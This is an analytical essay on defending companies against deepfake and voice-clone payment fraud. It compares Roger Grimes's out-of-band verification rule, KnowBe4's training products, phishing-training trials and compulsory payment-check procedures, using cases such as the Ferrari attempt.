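These experiments don't support Grimes's claim that a simple fake will fool 99% of people. Viewers caught 72% of deepfake videos, and even listeners who didn't know about the voice clones accepted them only about 80% of the time. But people who are told to look for fakes can catch about half by guessing, so the experiments make people seem better at detection than they are. The share of unsuspecting employees fooled by a good fake of their own boss could be well above 80%, but none of these experiments measured it. The evidence does support Grimes's weaker claim that ordinary people can't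 reliably catch fakes, and his advice depends only on that claim.

### KnowBe4's training and Carpenter's position

In December 2025, Grimes promoted a training product that makes a deepfake of an executive to show to staff. An administrator uploads a minute or two of video of the executive and chooses one of a few preset scripts. In the launch announcement, *Deepfake Training* (2025), KnowBe4 promises to teach employees which cues to look for. In *NEW Deepfake Training* (2026), an advertisement for a webinar on 14 January, it asks whether users will "spot it or fall for it".

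The training is closer to Grimes's rule than the marketing is. In a sample shown in the webinar, a fake executive praises the employee and asks for a private phone call. It then reveals that it is a deepfake and says the generic compliments and the request to talk outside normal channels should have raised suspicion. It ends by telling the employee to verify through a separate, approved channel. These red flags are in the request, and the sample doesn't mention blinking or lighting. The product manager, Chris Littlefield, points out small flaws around the mouth and teeth only afterwards, as signs that companies could train staff to spot.

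The training supports Grimes's advice if it teaches employees that a fake can look exactly like their boss, so they can't rely on appearance. But if they learn to look for bad teeth instead, the training could make a fake with good teeth more convincing. Which lesson they remember and whether it changes what they do are separate questions.

Carpenter has moved closer to Grimes's view. In January 2025 he was recommending live tests and lists of visual flaws, though he warned that looking for flaws would become less reliable. A year later he told the webinar audience that he rarely teaches people to look for such flaws, because a real person on a genuine call may also blink oddly or have a poor connection. He used the Connolly video as an example. He said that a supporter's shout sounded too close to the microphone and that the background noise changed while a reporter was speaking, but he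 could think of an innocent explanation for both.

He now teaches people to first freeze when a message produces a surge of panic, urgency or hope, and to name the feeling. They then ask what story the message tells and why it arrived, and check its claims or, at work, report it to the security team. Unlike Grimes's rule, this method covers videos that make no request, because people can still ask why they are seeing them. Its weakness is that a calm, routine call may produce no surge of feeling.

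Companies can use the two approaches together if they never skip an out-of-band check because a picture looks clean or a test was passed. Grimes fell into that trap with the romance scam victims, who took a successful test as proof. A visible flaw, a failed live test or a software alert is still a good reason to make the check, even when the request looks ordinary.

False alarms limit how much detection software can add. In the previous section's invented example, Grimes's rule missed ten frauds among 989,901 honest requests. Suppose all of those requests came by live video, and the company screened them with a system as accurate as the one Firc and colleagues tested. It would catch nearly all ten frauds but also flag about 110,000 honest callers, or more than 11,000 for each extra fraud caught. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in nine to about one in a thousand before an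 alert was as good a reason to check as Grimes's two traits. Until then, a company would do better to use the software only for the few calls where a mistake would be very expensive, such as those about large transfers.

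## Whether employees will question a request, and what procedures add

Grimes's rule stops a fraud only if the request looks unusual and the employee notices this and then makes the check. In his January 2025 post on celebrity romance scams, he says that how well employees learn and practise the rule will likely determine whether criminals hack their organisation. This is a bold claim, and researchers have tested a similar one.

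### Requests that look routine

A fraudulent request can look like ordinary work. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) lists details that criminals can fabricate to add credibility, including project codenames and references to a company's approval chain.

Dull messages can work very well. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent to its staff. An email about vacation policy got 30.8% of recipients to click, and one about the dress code got 27.7%. Two emails about a problem with an account or password got less than 2% each. Dullness can't be the whole explanation, because an email about enrolling for benefits got only 7.6%.

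Grimes could reply that employees should apply his two questions to each part of a request, including the account number. That would catch the altered invoice if someone noticed that one line had changed. Software can compare the number with the one on file more reliably than a person with forty invoices to process.

### Deceptions that last for months

In a romance scam, the victim may pay many times. By the tenth payment, the request is neither unexpected nor new.

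Grimes's post describes a woman who believed that the musician Yanni loved her and needed money to divorce his wife, Linda Evans. Grimes told her that Yanni had never married Evans, which she could easily have confirmed. She broke off contact with Grimes and kept paying until she had no money left. A scammer posing as Brad Pitt encouraged another woman to leave her husband, and she sent the scammer $850,000 from her divorce.

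In the post, Grimes advises readers to do his usual two-point check before acting or "reacting too emotionally". He wants them to treat pictures, audio and video as warily as they treat email.

This advice works best early in a long deception, because the first contact is always unexpected and the first request for money is new. A later check can also work if victims don't treat earlier messages from an unverified person as proof that they know that person. An employee who has exchanged twenty messages with a supposed lawyer should still ask whether anyone has confirmed the lawyer's identity.

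The woman who believed in Yanni, by contrast, didn't want to check the fact Grimes gave her. An employee who feels flattered to be part of a secret takeover may not want to check either, so a company needs somebody outside the conversation to do it.

### Jobs where urgency and secrecy are normal

People who work on acquisitions often get urgent, confidential requests. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) analyse an invented call in which a fake chief executive demands a transfer for a secret deal. They note that any one pressure tactic is common in legitimate business. They suggest looking for several that build up together, especially when the caller discourages verification. They consider it an open question whether signs such as unusual requests or sudden changes of topic can reliably separate deceptive calls from honest ones.

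This is more of a problem for long lists of red flags than for Grimes's two-point check, which doesn't rely on urgency or secrecy. He also asks employees to verify the request, not refuse it, so a real chief executive with a real deal loses only a few minutes. Trying to verify the request may also reveal more than its urgency did. In the invented call, the employee asks to confirm with the chief financial officer, and the caller says there is no time. An honest executive might be annoyed but would have little reason to forbid the check.

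The extra work is harder to dismiss. As the earlier numerical example showed, staff may have to make ten times as many checks when most requests are new. People who make hundreds of checks without finding a fraud may well start to skip them.

### Checking up on a superior

Under Grimes's rule, a junior employee has to tell someone who sounds like the chief executive that they will ring back. Most people probably overestimate how willing they would be to do so. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a summary of research by Jan-Willem Bullée, reports that only 3% of Dutch academics surveyed said they would give a stranger their office key. For *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullee, Montoya and colleagues sent 31 people to ask 118 employees for their keys. According to CREST, 59% of employees without training handed them over, as did 37% of those who had received information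 about scams.

Ringing back is easier than refusing, though, and a company can make it easier still by telling staff what to say. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), 240 people played a company secretary and took calls from an AI voice. One call tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number. Of the 116 participants who didn't give the real information, 48 put the caller off without refusing outright, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. Some of those who did refuse cited company policy.

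Managers matter here too. A chief executive who snaps at the first employee to ring back will probably not get a second call.

### Whether training changes behaviour

The San Diego experiment is the best test of ordinary phishing training, and it found little benefit. For the eight-month study in 2023, the medical centre randomly assigned 19,789 employees to a control group or to one of four kinds of training. Employees in the training groups who clicked on a simulated phishing link saw a lesson, while those in the control group saw an error page. On average, the training groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Over the eight months, 56% of all staff clicked at least once.

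The 1.7 points measure the value of running the programme, not of studying a lesson, because only people who clicked got a lesson and over half of the lessons ended within ten seconds. Staff who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who got one but didn't finish. They may have been more careful people, but Ho and colleagues found no such benefit among staff who finished a static page, which suggests that some of those who finished the interactive lesson learned from it.

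The medical centre also required annual security training, using material from KnowBe4. Staff who had completed it recently were no less likely to click than those who had completed it long before. Everyone was supposed to take it, so the comparison can't rule out a small, lasting benefit for all staff, but it is evidence against the idea that a yearly course leaves people noticeably more alert for the next few months.

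Other research on email has reached similar conclusions. Rozema and Davis (2025) drew the conclusion in their title, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, from a large reproduction of earlier work. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain (2024) found that training at an organisation helped by periodically reminding staff of the threat, and that staff rarely read the lessons.

One result in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging for Grimes. The study analysed 17 phishing simulations involving 19,341 university employees. Clicking on one simulation and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that used emotion or rules of thumb, or urged people to report suspicious messages, could largely remove this effect, while lessons that marked up the clues in the email made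 it slightly worse. The university hadn't run a randomised trial of lesson designs, so this is only a hint, but it favours teaching a short rule with a clear action over a list of flaws to spot.

The best evidence for training comes from people who practised. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 27,162 mobile money users in Uganda. The training was an audio game played over the phone, in which users made choices under time pressure during simulated scams. It taught them to pause, verify through trusted channels, and then refuse, leave or report, which is very close to Grimes's advice. Six to nine months later, trained users were losing 20% less money to fraud. Text message reminders did not help people who hadn't played.

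The people in this trial were consumers protecting their own money, with no boss on the phone. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud* also describes the behaviour recorded at the end of the project as self-reported. Still, the trial shows that people can learn a routine like Grimes's by telephone and benefit from it months later.

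The effects of practice don't always last so well. Tattan-Birch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Love, Lies and Learning in Online Dating*, tested a game about romance scams on 4,201 British adults. Immediately afterwards, players responded correctly to 85% of scam messages, compared with 60% in the control group. Four weeks later the figures were 75% and 70%. Players also gave more encouraging replies to honest messages than the control group did, so the game didn't make them suspicious of everyone.

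### From email to telephone calls

Email experiments measure whether someone clicks on a link, which takes a second. A payment usually takes longer and involves several steps, so an employee has more chances to stop, but a caller can also answer doubts and keep up the pressure. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a press release from a company that sells phone simulations, says that help desk staff often sense something is wrong but the attacker moves too fast for them to begin verification. The San Diego percentages therefore don't apply to calls. Employees would probably engage just as poorly with lessons on voice cloning, though, because a dull lesson is easy to close whatever its subject.

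The few telephone experiments suggest that recent warnings help. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, had callers ask 48 university staff to install software. In the control group, 12 of 26 complied. Among staff given a leaflet and a card holder reading "Verify all requests", only one of the 11 called a week later complied, compared with six of the 11 called after two weeks. The groups are very small, and the researchers moved people who couldn't remember the material into the control group, so the figures for the leaflet groups cover only those who remembered it.

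In the AI voice experiment, 46 of 60 participants gave away information when their instructions contained no warning. With the strongest warning, which told them that phone scammers had already attacked the company, 20 of 60 did. The researchers recruited the groups one after another. Participants also got the warning just before the calls, so an employee trained months earlier would probably do worse. None of these experiments tested whether trained employees would question a deepfake call imitating their own boss.

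### What KnowBe4 has to gain

KnowBe4 employs Grimes and sells the kind of training he recommends. In September 2026 it was also promoting simulated phone attacks. This commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence for claims about what the training achieves, but it doesn't count against his rule, which anyone can use for free.

KnowBe4's *The Workforce Has a Blind Spot, and It’s Ringing* (2026) reports that at the average customer, the share of employees susceptible to phishing falls from 33.1% to 4.1% within a year. This before-and-after figure has no untrained group for comparison. That matters because the San Diego results show that a company could go from about 31% to 2% by replacing the vacation email with a password email, even if nobody had learned anything. KnowBe4 may have kept its tests equally hard, but the two percentages don't show whether it did.

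KnowBe4 also cites Verizon's annual breach report as showing that phone-centric attacks are 40% more successful than email phishing. According to Help Net Security, that figure compares median click rates in simulations, which were 2% for phone-centric attacks, including text messages, and 1.4% for email, a gap of 0.6 percentage points.

In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value*, Grimes defends training against a speaker at the Black Hat security conference who argued that it doesn't work. The talk was probably *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (2025), by Dameff and Mirian of the San Diego team, which included an audience poll on the question. Grimes says that about 90% of the audience thought training worked, that many walked out, and that almost any company with a formal programme would say it delivers value. He calls the speaker's sample limited,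 which is fair in that it came from one organisation. But an audience poll can't refute a randomised trial, and companies without a control group can't easily tell whether their training works.

### Making the check compulsory

Ariana Mirian, who co-wrote the San Diego study, suggested to KPBS (2025) that security teams might do better to invest in defences that move responsibility from the user to the system. For payments, that means requiring a check on every payment of a given kind, such as those to a new or changed account or above a set amount. CyberAware's *How to train staff to spot deepfake video call scams* recommends a written rule that nobody makes a payment based on a video or voice call alone.

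Under such a rule, employees check a request even if it looks normal and they suspect nothing. They phone to verify the altered invoice because the account number has changed. Calling the boss also doesn't imply that the boss might be an impostor, because everyone gets the same call.

A compulsory step can also catch frauds that Grimes's rule would miss. Ho, Khushu and Raza cite a suspected deepfake job applicant in Japan who withdrew in 2026 when told to attend in person.

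The main procedure is to call back on a number the company recorded before the request arrived. This fails if criminals have already changed the recorded number, perhaps by posing as the supplier a month earlier, so a change of phone number needs the same check as a change of bank account. CyberAware advises keeping the list of numbers outside email and chat, where an intruder might alter it. The employee also has to place the call, because a familiar number on an incoming call proves very little. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers tested scam calls on seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned voice and a forged caller ID, and found the combination highly persuasive.

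Approval by two people helps only if the second person checks something independently, rather than signing because the first has. In the New York case, one firm's operations department stopped a transfer that an employee had already authorised. But a staged meeting like the one in Hong Kong might fool two employees as easily as one. Criminals can also avoid the second approval by splitting a large sum into smaller payments, unless the company bases the requirement on the total going to each recipient.

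Waiting periods remove deadline pressure and leave time for a callback, but they may achieve little if nobody makes the call. The Hong Kong employee discovered the fraud after about a week, so a one-day hold would probably have only delayed the loss. Real deals also have deadlines, and if a company makes exceptions for them, criminals will ask for the same exceptions.

A shared code word is quick, and the participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no other immediate defence for families. It suits a large company less well because many people would have to know it, and any of them could forget it or give it away. A fake executive might even get it by asking the employee to say it first, so a caller who knows the word is not necessarily the real executive.

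### The attempt on Ferrari

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive used an improvised version of a code word. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) bases its account on unnamed sources and on messages that Bloomberg had seen. The executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to be from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but came from an unfamiliar number. They mentioned a big acquisition, a nondisclosure agreement and the need for discretion. The executive then received a call from someone convincingly imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said the matter was too confidential for his usual phone and asked for a currency-hedge transaction.

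The executive became suspicious and then began to notice slightly mechanical intonations. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked him which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Ferrari declined to comment.

In this account the odd request came first, as Grimes would hope, and the flaws in the voice strengthened an existing suspicion. No compulsory procedure played any reported part, so the outcome depended on one alert person. The executive asked the question on the caller's own line, so it wasn't an out-of-band check, and it worked because the caller couldn't answer. A criminal who had read the executive's messages might have known the title, and a correct answer would then have been misleading, like the doctored photos sent to the romance scam victims Grimes describes. Calling Vigna on his usual number would have been safer.

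### Where Grimes and the procedures differ

Grimes and the supporters of compulsory procedures both want someone to confirm the request through a channel the criminals don't control before the money moves. Grimes relies on employees to make this check when they judge a request to be unexpected and new, while a compulsory procedure requires it for certain types of payment.

For company payments, a procedure is a better prompt to check a request than an employee's own alertness. The training trials give little reason to expect every employee to be alert on the day a fraudster calls. A payment form that can't be submitted without the name and number of the person called back reminds employees to check before the money is sent. The extra work is also easier to control, because a company can count how many payments go to new accounts each month.

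But a company can't write a procedure for everything a criminal might want. Payment controls won't apply when someone asks an employee for a password, a confidential report or gift cards. Employees can also break a procedure when a superior tells them to. In the invented call that Ho, Khushu and Raza analyse, the employee asks for the usual approval form, and the supposed chief executive replies that they are "skipping the normal process on this one". An employee who has learned Grimes's rule should recognise that instruction as unexpected and new, and ring the chief executive's usual number.
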